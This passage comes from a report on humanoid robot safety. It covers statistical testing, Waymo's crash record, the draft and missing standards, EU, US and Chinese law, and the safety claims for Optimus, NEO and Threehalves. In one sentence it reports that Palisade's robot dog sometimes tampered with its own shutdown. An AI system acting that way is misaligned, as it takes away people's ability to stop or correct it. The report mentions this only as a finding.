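If they start out 95% sure, they need no hours of testing. The result then depends entirely on that prior belief, which will most likely come from the engineers who designed the robot. A reviewer should ask how often similar engineers have been right when they were equally sure, but makers of humanoid robots have almost no track record from which to answer.

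### Proving part of it

A mathematical proof can remove some situations from the testing. Suppose engineers prove that the robot can't seriously injure anyone during 99% of its working time, for instance because locked gates keep people out. The robot can then meet the overall target even if its fatal injury rate during the other 1% is 100 times that target, so testers need about 1.8 million hours in that 1% instead of 180 million under all conditions.

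That is still a lot of testing, and the remaining conditions are likely to be the difficult ones, such as maintenance or a person trapped inside the gates. A proof also applies only to a mathematical description of the robot. If a latch sticks in a way the description omits, people may be within the robot's reach during some of the supposedly safe hours. Engineers can broaden the description to allow for more such deviations, but He and colleagues warn that this tends to make the proven limit on risk too high to be useful.

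### Provable probabilistic safety

The proposal by He and colleagues to prove that a robot's overall risk is below a threshold θ, which they call provable probabilistic safety, brings several of these methods together. Engineers first prove that the robot is safe in as many situations as they can. For the rest, they run simulations and have to show that

*observed failure rate* + *E*₁ + *E*₂ + *E*₃ < θ.

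The first error, *E*₁, comes from running a limited number of simulations. *E*₂ comes from differences between how the real and simulated robots behave, and *E*₃ comes from differences between the real world and the simulated one.

This breakdown is useful because it shows that more computing power, even enough to run a billion more simulations, reduces *E*₁ but not the other two errors. Suppose a simulated robot never kills anyone, but the simulator leaves out a kind of slippery floor on which the real robot would kill someone once in a million hours. That omission alone would hide a death rate 60 times the American rate for deaths at work.

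To limit the second and third errors, engineers need data from real robots in real buildings, including data on rare events, which they were short of to begin with. He and colleagues acknowledge that both errors are hard to calculate. They suggest comparing simulated and real results and refining the simulator where the two differ most, but this is a research plan, not a finished method. Some of the statistical techniques they recommend also produce the rule of three. With one technique, after *N* independent trials without a failure, the confidence that the failure rate is below ε is 1 − (1 − ε)^*N*, so 95% confidence again takes about 3/ε trials.

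It is also hard to decide what failure rate to allow. For robots that handle objects, He and colleagues cite one failure in 10,000 items. A robot that handles 1,000 items a day would fail every ten days on average, which is acceptable if the failure is a dropped parcel but not if it is a broken arm. They also propose lowering the allowed failure rate gradually as the robot improves. That is realistic, but it means the first customers, and the people around them, face more risk than later ones.

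### What a large field record looks like

Driverless taxis have operated for far more hours than humanoids. Waymo, which runs them in five American urban areas, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. At an average of 15 miles an hour, that would be about 18 million hours, nearly 300 times Agility's total and a tenth of the 180 million hours in the calculation for deaths at work.

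In those miles, Waymo's cars were in about three crashes that seriously injured or killed someone. The company calculates that average human drivers would have been in about 58 over the same distance in the same areas, so its cars had 95% fewer. They also had 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury and 93% fewer that injured pedestrians.

Chance matters with only three serious crashes, but even the 95% upper limit of about 0.03 per million miles is well below the human rate of 0.21. A fleet with no serious crashes could show an improvement over human drivers after about 14 million miles. Showing an improvement in fatal crashes takes far more miles because they are rarer. Even a fleet with none in 271 million miles could only show that its rate was below about 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is close to the American average for all driving.

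The comparison is possible because there is reasonably good data on both human drivers and driverless cars. Police record crashes involving human drivers, and states estimate how far people drive. A federal order requires companies such as Waymo to report even minor crashes. Waymo adjusts the human crash rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. It publishes the underlying data so others can check the results, and its methods have appeared in peer-reviewed journals.

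Waymo's record has limits. The human figures exclude motorways, and none of the cities gets much snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars, so beating it doesn't show that the cars are safer than a sober, attentive person in a new one. The record also combines many versions of the software, so it is stronger evidence about how Waymo develops and releases software than about the latest version.

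Waymo decides whether a new version is safe enough before releasing it, on the basis of its safety case, and uses this record afterwards to check whether such decisions were sound. A maker of humanoids could work in the same order, starting with robots behind gates and letting them out as the evidence grows. But it would have to record how many hours each version spends within reach of people, and in what kind of place, as well as every injury, fall and intervention. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), no humanoid company publishes even its hours per robot or the share of tasks that need a person's help.

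## Who checks the evidence: standards, certification and law

The company that runs these tests may be the only one to look at the results. Whether an outsider checks them depends on where the robot works, who buys it and which of its parts rely on AI.

Company announcements rarely make this clear, because words like "certified" and "compliant" can stand for very different amounts of outside scrutiny. A maker of humanoids might point to any of these:

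| What exists | What it means | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary standard | Experts have agreed on requirements that a company may choose to follow | "Designed to ISO 10218" on a data sheet sounds like a test result. |
| Developer's own declaration | The company states that its robot meets the rules | The CE mark looks like an official seal, but most machine makers attach it after checking their own work. |
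| Certificate for a part | An independent body has checked, say, the safety controller | "Contains a certified safety controller" sounds like "certified robot". |
| Certificate for a whole robot | An independent body has checked the robot against a named standard | The standard may cover electric shock and fire but not falling on people. |
| Approval of one installation | Somebody has checked this robot doing this job in this aisle | The next customer may assume that it covers their warehouse too. |
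| Legal duty | A company must do something, and the state can punish it if it doesn't | A duty to keep workers safe can sound as if the government has tested the robot. |

Such a claim is easier to judge when we know who did the checking, what they checked and which document they checked it against. For a walking robot, the last of these is the hardest to establish, because the most relevant document is still a draft.

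### The missing standard for robots that balance

Three international standards come close to covering a humanoid in a warehouse. The proposal for a new one, BSI's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*, explains why none of them does:

- ISO 10218 covers industrial robots and their installation, but not the risks of a robot that moves around.
- ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks and excludes machines that have to balance actively.
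- ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots, does not deal with industrial workplaces.

According to ISO, another draft standard, for other industrial mobile robots, also excludes robots that balance to stay upright. A certifier could therefore check a humanoid's arms against one standard and its electrical system against another without considering what happens when it falls over.

ISO 25785-1, *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is meant to fill this gap. It covers these robots whether they travel on legs, wheels or something else, and it addresses foreseeable misuse as well as intended use.

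By June 2026 the standard had reached the committee draft stage, when the technical committee's members comment on the text. Two more votes follow, and each needs the approval of at least 75% of the national members who vote (ISO, 2026). Novanta, a parts maker that takes part in the drafting, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which suggests the standard will be finished in mid-2028. Robot Today's forecast of 2026 or 2027, in *Humanoid Robotics Standards HEIS 2026 vs. the International Landscape*, therefore looks optimistic.

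The finished standard will cover only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so its largest omission is homes and public places. ISO points to other standards for those settings, such as ISO 13482, but Robot Today notes that ISO 13482 was not designed for two-legged walking or for robots whose AI makes its own decisions. Small children and others for whom no agreed force limits exist will therefore also have no standard designed for the robots that might fall on them.

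The draft also excludes any robot whose speed and direction an operator fully controls. A humanoid steered remotely through the aisle would be outside the standard, although it would fall just as hard as one that steers itself. The draft doesn't cover the hazards of freezers or nuclear sites either, so it would not fully cover Spot's work at Sellafield. It deals only with the robot, and a second part, on installations, is to follow separately. Until it does, a certifier will have no matching standard for the aisle.

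Robot Today describes R15.108, an American technical report that offers a voluntary method for analysing the fall hazards of legged robots.

### China's standards for humanoids

China is writing standards for humanoid robots faster than anyone else, but most of them don't exist yet. In February 2026 it released a six-part system that 120 institutions, companies and users developed together, according to Tang's *China Releases Its First Humanoid Robot Standard System* (2026). The system is closer to a plan for writing standards, although Robot Today treats it as a complete national standard. In August the industry ministry was still proposing to draw up at least 100 key standards by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026).

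China's first six national standards for humanoid robots came out in October and take effect on 1 April 2027, according to 央视网's *首批人形机器人领域国家标准发布* (2026). They are voluntary. Anhuinews' *Anhui Takes an Active Part in Developing China's First National Standards* (2026) calls them "recommended", and Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives the number of one as GB/T 48317, in which the T marks a recommended standard.

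Most of the published figures concern how well a robot works. In 北京日报's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), E Lei, whose organisation led the drafting of the part on motion control, calls them minimum requirements. A humanoid should be able to walk stably at 1 metre a second or more on flat ground with no load, update its sense of its own posture at least 200 times a second, and succeed in at least 90% of its attempts to grasp a rigid object. These figures are useful to a buyer, but a robot could meet all three and still be dangerous.

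The clearest safety figure is an advised top speed of 0.5 metres a second near people. The newspaper calls this a safety red line, but it is only advice in a voluntary standard. It also isn't slow enough to make contact safe. Under the collision model for factory robots, a 70-kilogram humanoid that walks into an adult's chest with its whole mass behind it should be moving no faster than about 0.35 metres a second. Walking slowly also does little to reduce the impact if the robot falls.

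Mandatory standards would matter more, because Chinese law forbids companies to make, import or sell products that fail them. On 2 December 2026 the industry ministry (工业和信息化部) published *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026), which proposes nine for humanoids. The ministry is inviting comments from 3 to 9 December on whether to put the nine on its drafting plan, and none of them is in force.

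Three of the nine standards cover electrical safety, mechanical safety and ethics, according to *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026). The ethics standard would require a robot to keep reminding people that it is a robot, to get the user's consent before intimate physical contact, and to carry a unique code that nobody can alter. The mechanical standard could do more to prevent injuries if, for example, it set contact limits for children or required robots to stop without falling.

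Requirements like these also need agreed tests, or each company will measure its robot however it likes. One of the six October standards describes a common platform for testing in simulation. 证券时报's *人形机器人试验方法系列国家标准编制工作启动* reports that drafting of a national series of standards on test methods began in August.

### What European law will require

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. For most machines, the maker will still assess its own product, sign a declaration and attach the CE mark. Products on a short list need an assessment by a notified body, which is an independent organisation that a national government has designated.

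That list includes safety components that use machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" to perform a safety function. It also includes machines with such systems built in, but the notified body has to assess only those systems. A neural network that detects people and stops the robot may therefore need outside assessment, while the model that chooses the robot's movements does not unless it performs a safety function.

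That is a sensible place to draw the line for collisions. But it means that only the maker judges whether it has dealt with the harm the model could do within the permitted movements. A maker could also argue that a detector it trained once and then froze isn't evolving, and so doesn't belong on the list.

The regulation sets further requirements for machines whose behaviour evolves and that work with some autonomy:

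- The control system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space.
- People must be able to correct the machine at all times.
- Software that performs safety functions must allow for a record of its safety-related decisions, kept for a year so that authorities can check it.

The first requirement is awkward for a company that sells a robot to do anything its owner asks, because the company has to define the task. The second is close to what AI researchers mean by accepting correction. Palisade's robot dog would have had trouble meeting it, because it sometimes tampered with its own shutdown.

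European standards can make it easier for a maker to comply with the law. DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability* lists ISO 25785-1 as a planned European standard too. If the European Commission then cites it in the EU's official journal, a robot built to the standard will be presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. A maker could still ignore the standard but would have to show another way that its robot complies.

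The EU AI Act adds a second set of duties for high-risk AI, including risk management and human oversight. As passed in 2024, the Act classes AI as high-risk if the AI is a safety component of a product that needs outside assessment, so which robots the duties cover depends largely on the machinery list. Robot Today gives August 2027 as the start date for AI in regulated products, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties to August 2028 at the latest.

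### What American law requires

No US federal agency has to approve a humanoid's safety before it starts work in a warehouse. OSHA, the workplace-safety regulator, has no standard specifically for robots. It relies on general rules, such as those on guarding machines and cutting their power during maintenance, and on the employer's duty to keep the workplace free of recognised hazards that are likely to kill or seriously injure someone.

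Voluntary standards have some force here because they help show which hazards the industry recognises. The main one is R15.06, the American version of ISO 10218. According to Robot Today, a new edition came out in October 2025. The duty falls on the employer, so a warehouse operator can be held responsible for a humanoid it did not design, even if the maker never showed it a safety case.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission is responsible for robots in homes. It can seek a recall when a product turns out to be dangerous, but it doesn't approve products before sale and has no mandatory standard for humanoids. Shop customers may not be covered by either the Commission or OSHA, because OSHA protects the staff and a robot built for other businesses may not count as a consumer product. An injured customer could still sue, which gives companies a reason to be careful but doesn't make them show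 anyone their evidence beforehand.

In late July 2026 the Trump administration announced the newest federal measure, restrictions on new humanoid and four-legged robots made in China. *Terrifying Rescue Robot Comes With Instructions To 'Kill It'* (2026), a Newsweek article, reports that officials feared foreign adversaries could use connected robots to collect data, carry out surveillance or remotely interfere with operations.

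These worries are reasonable, given how easily researchers took over Unitree's robots. But a ban by country of origin is a crude test of security, because an American robot can have the same kind of flaw. The ban also has little to do with whether a robot can stop without falling on someone, and it doesn't require US makers to produce any more evidence that their robots can.

### Who has to report an injury

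American employers must report a work-related death to OSHA within 8 hours, and a work-related amputation, loss of an eye or hospital admission within 24. OSHA publishes the severe injury reports, which is where Sanders and colleagues found their 77 robot accidents. But employers don't have to report a broken arm if a hospital treats it without admitting the worker. They also don't have to give the robot's model or software version, so a researcher may be unable to tell whether several injuries involved different robots or the same faulty update.

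Companies that make, import or sell household robots must tell the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, normally within 24 hours, when they learn of a defect that could create a substantial hazard. The law restricts what the agency can publish, so other owners may hear nothing until a recall. Since December 2024, the EU has required makers of consumer products to notify authorities of serious accidents, but those reports don't necessarily reach the public either.

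None of these rules requires companies to publish their robots' falls, near misses or hours of operation. Without the hours, even a complete list of injuries can't give an injury rate. Humanoids also have no equivalent of the federal order on reporting driverless-car crashes. The safety records that the Machinery Regulation requires might contain many near misses, but their purpose is to show authorities that the machine complies.

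China may be building part of what a reporting system would need. A platform that can give each humanoid robot a unique identity from manufacture to recycling opened in June 2026, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026). If investigators could use it to look up the hardware and software of a robot that hurt someone, they could find out which other robots had the same fault, but only if somebody reported the injury.

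### Requiring tests now or waiting

Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Emerging Risks from Embodied AI Require Urgent Policy Action* that existing policies for industrial robots and autonomous vehicles don't cover the full range of risks from AI that acts in the physical world. They call for mandatory testing and certification, and for clearer rules on who is liable. The gaps in standards support their assessment. Fairness is another reason for these measures, because the person a robot injures is often someone, such as a visiting child, who didn't choose to buy it and can't ask to see the test results.

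The best argument for waiting is that an early rule may require the wrong thing. For example, a rule requiring walking robots to cut their power as soon as they lost contact with their controller would make them fall over. A law requiring a certified failure rate for every part of the stop function would keep two-legged robots away from people, because nobody knows how to calculate that rate for the balancing software. That may be the right outcome for now, but legislators should choose it deliberately rather than cause it by copying a clause written for robot arms.

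Novanta says ISO 25785-1 is meant to avoid this problem by defining safe outcomes and letting manufacturers decide how to achieve them. Novanta, a supplier to the industry, has an interest in flexible rules, but the approach is sensible. The problem calls for careful drafting but hardly justifies having no rules. In the interview with 北京日报, E Lei argues for starting early. Older industries mass-produced first and added standards later, whereas China wanted to guide its humanoid makers from the outset without restricting their choice of technology.

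Britain's safety-case rules for offshore platforms show how a legal duty can work while the technology is still changing. A similar law could make a robot's maker show an independent reviewer why the robot is safe in homes and public places, whatever kind of legs or brakes it has. These reviews would be slow and expensive, and there may be too few reviewers who understand both robot models and functional safety. The law could also produce paperwork like the Nimrod safety case if reviewers were not free to reject what a maker submits.

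Compulsory reporting is easier to defend, because it doesn't require anyone to decide in advance how a robot should be built. It also removes a reason companies have to keep quiet when reporting is voluntary, which is that a company that publishes every fall by its robots looks worse than a competitor that publishes none.

If the 38,000 or so humanoids shipped in the first nine months of 2026 each ran for 1,000 hours a year, they would accumulate 38 million hours a year, nearly 600 times Agility's total for Digit. Data from those hours could show which kinds of robot hurt people, and where, before millions are in homes. It couldn't show that any particular model was safe, because the hours would be spread across many different robots.

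## Claims that rest on design: Tesla, 1X and Satyress

No law yet makes companies publish their evidence, so most people have to judge a robot's safety from interviews, videos and product pages. Five questions help to show how much a public safety claim is worth:

1. Which sense of control does it assert? Being able to overpower a robot is different from being able to stop it.
2. Which version of the robot does it cover, and in which operating conditions?
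3. What mechanism is supposed to make it true?
4. What kind of evidence does the company show?
5. Who outside the company has checked it?

Humanoid.Guide's online catalogue entry *OPTIMUS GEN 3* lists "Safe with humans" as "Yes", which doesn't answer any of the five questions.

Tesla, 1X and Satyress each argue that their robot's design protects people. These arguments deserve to be taken seriously, because a light arm stays light when the software crashes. But low weight reduces only the injuries that weight causes, and low speed and an awkward shape are limited in the same way.

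### Tesla's robot that people could outrun

Elon Musk announced Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, in August 2021. InsideEVs quotes him as saying "you can run away from it and most likely overpower it". The planned robot would be 1.73 metres tall, weigh 57 kilograms and move at up to 5 miles an hour (2.2 metres a second). Morris (2021), in *Elon Musk unveils Tesla robot, baffling analysts and thrilling the Internet*, adds that it would lift 150 pounds (68 kilograms).

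The claim is that a person can overpower the robot and a bystander can get away from it, because its strength and top speed are limited. This is a sensible design goal, since a motor that can't turn fast protects people whatever commands the AI sends. But the robot did not exist yet when the claim was made. The evidence on stage was an actor dancing in a body suit, so outsiders had nothing to check.

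Tesla has since made the robot faster. In December 2025 it posted a few seconds of video of Optimus running in a laboratory. unwire.hk (2025) reports an independent estimate of 3.8 metres a second, 70% above the 2021 limit. Tesla had not confirmed a speed when OFweek's *Figure AI Edges Out Tesla Optimus With a 4.0 m/s Sprint Record* (2025) appeared. The catalogue entry gives a lower speed of 10 kilometres an hour (2.8 metres a second), which is still above the 2021 limit.

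A fit adult can briefly run faster than 3.8 metres a second. In about six seconds, a robot moving at that speed would catch someone who runs at 3 metres a second and has a 5-metre head start. Many people can't run at all, and even the 2021 robot would have been faster than a person walking at 1.6 metres a second.

A humanoid shape does not keep a robot slow either. *The 9 absolute weirdest robots on planet Earth right now* (Taylor, 2026) describes a robot at the World Humanoid Robot Games in China that ran 100 metres two tenths of a second faster than Usain Bolt's record. Nobody had programmed it to stop, and it ran into a padded wall at full speed. The robot was not an Optimus, but its speed shows what motors can now do. Short battery life is somewhat reassuring, since many robots can run for only a few minutes.

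In the factory deaths, the victim was usually already within the robot's reach, and robots seldom hurt people by chasing them. A hand moving at 2 metres a second crosses half a metre in a quarter of a second, about as long as a person takes to react.

It is harder to say whether people can overpower Optimus, partly because its published weights conflict. The catalogue gives 52 kilograms, while Računalniške novice's *Tesla's humanoid robot Optimus now runs* (2025) gives 72.5 kilograms. Most adults could probably push over a robot of either weight, but it would fall with roughly 460 to 640 joules of energy, possibly onto someone else.

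Breaking free from Optimus's grip could be much harder. A robot that lifts 68 kilograms exerts about 670 newtons, nearly five times the limit for sustained force on an adult's chest, and motors don't tire as muscles do. Musk's "most likely" may be fair for a strong adult, but it is not for a child or a frail person. Tesla has talked about selling Optimus for household chores.

The claim also applies to a robot whose design isn't final. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) relays a report by The Information that the third-generation robots Tesla now builds are not the version it plans to sell. In October Musk said that parts of the design were still changing and that deliveries to other companies would start around the end of 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). The hands and some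 custom gears are among the unsolved parts. Musk also wants to make sure the robot doesn't wear out after a month, which matters for safety as well as cost if a worn gear can make it drop a load.

Lambert reports that Tesla confines the Optimus robots in its factories to tightly controlled, supervised areas and programs them for specific tasks. These restrictions probably protect workers far more than being able to run away from a robot does. They also make a year without injuries in those factories weak evidence that Optimus would be safe in a home.

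### Tesla's off-switches

Musk's later statements are about stopping the robot, which is a more useful sense of control. Dawn's *No Terminator* (2022) reports that Tesla was building in a stop button that nobody could tamper with. *Tesla shares Optimus robot's AI progress* (2023), from the enthusiasts' site Tesla Oracle, relays Musk's promise that owners could switch Optimus off with a remote control or their phone, and that Tesla would not be able to override them. It also points out what looks like a red switch on the back of the robot's neck in a Tesla video.

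Tesla's promise that it can't override the owner is good if separate hardware enforces it, but the next update could remove that protection if it is only a rule in the software.

Each of the three controls has a practical weakness. The control on the neck of a 1.73-metre robot is about 1.5 metres up, too high for a small child or many people in wheelchairs to reach. Someone the robot is holding from the front would have to reach around its head. A phone may be in another room, and in the five seconds it might take to find the right screen, a robot walking at 1 metre a second would travel 5 metres. The phone and the remote also need a working radio link to stop the robot, unless the robot is designed to stop when it loses the link.

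Neither report explains what Optimus does when someone presses the button. A two-legged robot might sit down before losing power, or it might lose power immediately and fall. The off-switches are promising, but without that detail and measured stopping times, the reports don't show how quickly or safely they would stop the robot.

### What Tesla's demonstrations show

In October 2024 Optimus robots served drinks and played games with guests at a Tesla event. Tesla did not advertise that people were helping control them. Milan Kovac, an Optimus engineer, later acknowledged that the robots were "human assisted to some extent", according to Axios' *Tesla Optimus humanoid robot needed human help at AI event*. At least one robot had told a guest the same thing.

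A party with human operators provides evidence about the robot's body and its operators, but it can't show how Optimus behaves around people when its own model controls it. Teleoperation is still a legitimate way to run a robot, and it may have made the evening safer.

A week later Tesla released a video of what the robot could do on its own, including avoiding people and obstacles. heise online's *Tesla* found that Tesla had sped up some of the video tenfold, including the part on avoiding obstacles. This matters for safety because a robot that seems to react in half a second at that speed really took five seconds, long enough for a person to walk 8 metres.

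Cuts in a video can also hide failures. The roboticist Ludovic Righetti notes in NYU Tandon's *Elon Musk's humanoid robot* that nearly every shot in one Optimus video lasted two or three seconds, and that scientific papers in the field require uncut footage.

In December 2025 an Optimus robot handing out water bottles at a Tesla event in Miami knocked some of them off a table, raised both hands towards its head and fell over backwards. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports in *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough* that some viewers thought the robot was copying an operator taking off a virtual-reality headset. Tesla did not immediately comment, and nobody outside the company knows the cause.

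If an operator did take off a headset, Optimus copied a movement that made no sense for it, and its control system failed to keep it upright. A well-designed system would detect that the operator had gone and put the robot in a stable stance. If nobody was operating it, the balance software failed during an easy task on a flat floor. One fall can't show how often Optimus falls, but under either explanation it shows that the robot could still fall at an event open to visitors.

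Musk has sometimes stressed that Optimus can act without teleoperation. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes his account of an Optimus that performed kung fu "just up in the open" at a film premiere in October 2025, with nobody controlling it. Tesla meant this as proof of what its AI can do. The account is worrying as evidence of control, because it describes a strong machine punching and kicking in a crowd with no operator. Eight months later, a much smaller humanoid kicked a boy in Urumqi while performing a similar routine.

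### 1X and the light household robot

1X, which began in Norway and moved to California, makes NEO, a humanoid for the home. The company's argument resembles Musk's, but it has gone much further in building a robot that fits the argument. NEO weighs about 30 kilograms, less than half as much as a typical humanoid. When 1X opened orders in October 2025, at $20,000 per robot, it planned to start delivering to American homes in 2026.

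1X says NEO is safe to have around mainly because it is light, its motors move the joints by pulling on tendons, and a soft polymer lattice under a knitted suit covers its body. The company also says NEO can lift about 70 kilograms and carry about 25.

The contact model for industrial robots shows how much the low weight helps. The first three rows below give the highest speed at which the whole robot could walk into a healthy adult without exceeding the limits, and the fourth assumes a centre of mass 0.9 metres up:

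| Contact | 70 kg robot | 30 kg robot |
|---|---|---|
| Chest, free to recoil | 0.35 m/s | 0.43 m/s |
| Chest, against a wall | 0.11 m/s | 0.16 m/s |
| Forehead, free to recoil | 0.16 m/s | 0.17 m/s |
| Energy of a fall from standing | 620 J | 260 J |
| Weight on a person underneath | 690 N | 290 N |

The main benefit of NEO's low weight is that an adult can push it off, drag it away or carry it out of the room, so people can probably overpower it, unlike the 129-kilogram Digit 5. Its falls also release less than half as much energy as Digit 5's. But as in the crash tests, the difference in weight hardly matters for a blow to a head that is free to move.

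The soft covering should help more with a blow to the head. In the standard's model, the forehead has a stiffness of 150 newtons per millimetre. If the covering were ten times softer than the forehead, the two together would have a stiffness of about 14 newtons per millimetre, and the permitted speed would rise from 0.17 to 0.57 metres a second. The covering would have to be thick enough to compress by about 9 millimetres without being squashed flat.

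The tendons also help the arm give way when it bumps into someone, because using them with strong, slow motors allows a low gear ratio. Most robot joints use gears to get slow, strong motion from a fast, weak motor, and anything that hits the joint has to spin the motor up through those gears. If the gears slow the motor down by a factor *N*, the rotor's effective inertia at the joint is *N*² times larger. A small rotor with an inertia of 0.0001 kg m² behind 100:1 gears feels like an extra 4 kilograms at a hand half a metre away, compared with 40 grams behind a 10:1 transmission.

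A joint that gives way easily also gives way when its power is cut, so a robot built with such joints collapses unless brakes hold its legs.

None of the three features limits how hard the robot can squeeze. Lifting 70 kilograms takes about 690 newtons, which is more than the 660 or so that breaks an upper jaw in the medical data. When NEO pushes against a standing person, its low weight limits the force, because its feet slip at perhaps 150 to 200 newtons. That limit doesn't apply when it squeezes something between its arms, because the arms push against each other. Software can cap the force, but then safety depends on how reliable the software is.

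Several other ways of getting hurt remain:

- *Falling on a small child.* A two-year-old weighs about 12 kilograms and can't push 30 kilograms away. The robot's weight is twice the sustained limit even for an adult's chest.
- *Falling downstairs.* From 3 metres up, NEO would release about 880 joules, more than a 70-kilogram robot does when it falls over on a flat floor.
- *What it carries.* A light robot can hold a knife or a pan of boiling water as easily as a heavy one.
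- *What it does gently.* Its build makes no difference to whether it brings someone the wrong tablets.

NEO's first owners depend partly on human operators for the last two. 1X said at launch that its staff could take over through a virtual-reality headset when the robot did not know how to do a chore. When Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal tried NEO that month, an operator controlled everything it did, and loading three things into a dishwasher took five minutes. An operator is likely to recognise a bread knife or a crawling baby, and people have time to get out of the way of a robot moving that slowly.

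But remote operation adds risks. The connection can drop while the robot is holding something hot, and anyone who hacks into it can control the robot in a stranger's home. 1X lets owners approve each session, put rooms off limits and blur people in the operator's view. Blurring protects privacy, but it could also hide a child's fingers on the edge of a drawer.

The operators also make it harder to tell which version of NEO the claim covers, because 1X wants the robot's own model to replace human judgement in more and more of the work. A year of safe teleoperation would be good evidence about the covering and the tendons, but very little evidence about that model.

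1X's launch material mostly described how NEO is built. The robot's selling point is gentle contact, which would be fairly cheap to test. An outside laboratory could measure the force and pressure of NEO's hardest blow and tightest squeeze, including with its force-limiting software switched off, and drop the robot onto a child-sized dummy. The claim that low weight makes NEO safer than a heavier robot is well founded, but those measurements are needed to show that it makes NEO safe in a house with small children.

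### Satyress and the robot with instructions for stopping it

Satyress, a two-person start-up in Auburn, California, is developing Threehalves, a robot with a human-like torso on a four-legged body that takes tools such as chainsaws in place of hands. It stands just under 7 feet (2.1 metres) tall and weighs 240 pounds (109 kilograms), according to The Debrief's *It’s Obviously Quite Over the Top*. Satyress warns on its website that the robot is "more dangerous than it looks" and shows people how to stop it, but does not suggest that anyone could overpower it.

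The operating conditions for Satyress's robot are unusually clear. A skilled worker steers it with a joystick from nearby and within sight, in forestry or disaster work, and never in homes or commercial buildings. Satyress plans little autonomy beyond what keeps the robot from damaging itself. Fox Weather's *Meet Threehalves* explains that the robot balances by itself, then takes up a stable position before its arms start work. Human control avoids most of the problems of relying on an AI's judgement, and the stable position means the saw isn't used at the moments when a walking robot is hardest to stop.

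Satyress also proposes some jobs that don't fit those conditions, such as work in wildfires, rubble searches and pitch darkness, where an operator can easily lose sight of the robot. The operator would then have to rely on the cameras in its nose and horns. Customer demand may also lead to uses even further from those conditions. Dezeen's *Satyress designs centaur-like robot to give workers “superpowers” for dangerous jobs* reports that the founder, Beau Gaston, has said police forces have asked about using it.

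Air pressure from reservoirs in the robot's chest and on its back holds pins out of the joints, and if the pressure is lost, the pins lock every joint. A lorry's parking brake fails safe in the same way. Locking the joints makes much more sense on four legs than on two, because a robot that freezes with its feet spread can stay standing. 80 Level's *This Robot Is Supposed to Be a Rescuer* quotes the company's site, which gives stability after a loss of motor control as a reason for the four legs.

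The brake's safety depends on whether air pressure applies or releases it. Electronics For You's *Disaster Response Robot Tackles Dangerous Rescue Tasks Remotely Safely* describes a brake powered by pressurised tanks. If air pressure applied the brake, a burst tank would leave the robot without one. The Debrief's version, based on an interview with the company, is the safe design, in which air pressure releases the brake.

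Even so, locking everything at once can cause trouble while the robot is moving. If its centre of mass is 1 metre up and 0.4 metres behind its front feet, it will tip forwards when all its joints lock on level ground at more than about 1.3 metres a second. Downhill, it will tip at lower speeds. Pins also need holes to drop into. If the holes are 10 degrees apart, the tip of a saw 1.3 metres from the shoulder can travel another 20 centimetres or so before the joint locks. A chainsaw will also keep running after the arm locks, unless the same loss of pressure cuts the engine or brakes the chain.

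Satyress's pictures suggest that people can trigger the locks by shooting or stabbing the reservoirs. Its representative told The Debrief that no software or control system "can be guaranteed to never have any kind of control issue". Few robot companies say this so plainly, and it is the right reason to want a way to stop the robot without software.

Puncturing the tank is a poor emergency procedure. Someone with a knife has to come within reach of the saw, and someone with a gun may miss the tank and hit the operator. *Terrifying Rescue Robot Comes With Instructions To 'Kill It'* adds that shooting a malfunctioning robot could be illegal. In a 5-litre tank, a 9-millimetre bullet hole would halve the pressure in about a third of a second, but a 1-millimetre puncture would take nearly half a minute, and different joints may lock at different times. A valve that the operator holds shut by radio,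 and that opens when the signal stops, would trigger the same locks without a gun.

The emergency stop button is on the robot's stomach, between its arms. If an arm and saw reach 1.3 metres and a person's arm reaches 0.7, anyone who presses the button has to stand well inside the area the saw can sweep. The operator is too far away to reach it, and the four-legged body blocks anyone approaching from behind. The button is useful mainly to a technician who is already working on the robot at close range. That makes it worth having, because so many robot deaths happen during maintenance, but it doesn't help a logger who sees the robot turning towards a colleague.

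Electronics For You also describes a raised palm as a signal to halt the robot. That would work from a distance as long as a camera could see the hand and software could recognise it. Both are doubtful in thick smoke.

The robot's standard horns slow it down a lot in an ordinary doorway, and Satyress can fit larger ones that make it impossible to get through, according to The Debrief. Dezeen reports that even the standard horns don't fit through. Either way, the horns help keep the robot out of buildings without any software, which is a clever and cheap idea. This protects people indoors, but not the crew who work beside the robot in a forest, who are most at risk.

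Gaston also defends the robot's frightening appearance as a warning, and the company compares it to the appearance of a lathe or a mill. A warning helps when the danger is real and easy to underestimate, but safety engineers treat warnings as the last resort.

There is very little evidence for any of this. In the summer of 2026 Threehalves was not yet a functional robot. Satyress was still testing components, its pictures were mostly static renders, and it expected a commercial version to be more than two years away. Gaston called it a "half-built robot", and the lower half, on which the argument about stability depends, was still in development. Tests on a single joint can show that a pin drops when the air escapes. To test whether the whole machine stays upright, Satyress will have to finish the legs, then lock every joint in mid-stride on a slope, with the saw running and nobody nearby.

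## Claims that rest on tests and certification: Agility and Figure

Agility and Figure have both run humanoids in customers' buildings, so they can cite test results and inspections as well as design. Tests and inspections should be stronger evidence than design features such as a light arm or a brake. But people can easily quote a genuine result for one robot in one building as if it applied to a different robot elsewhere.

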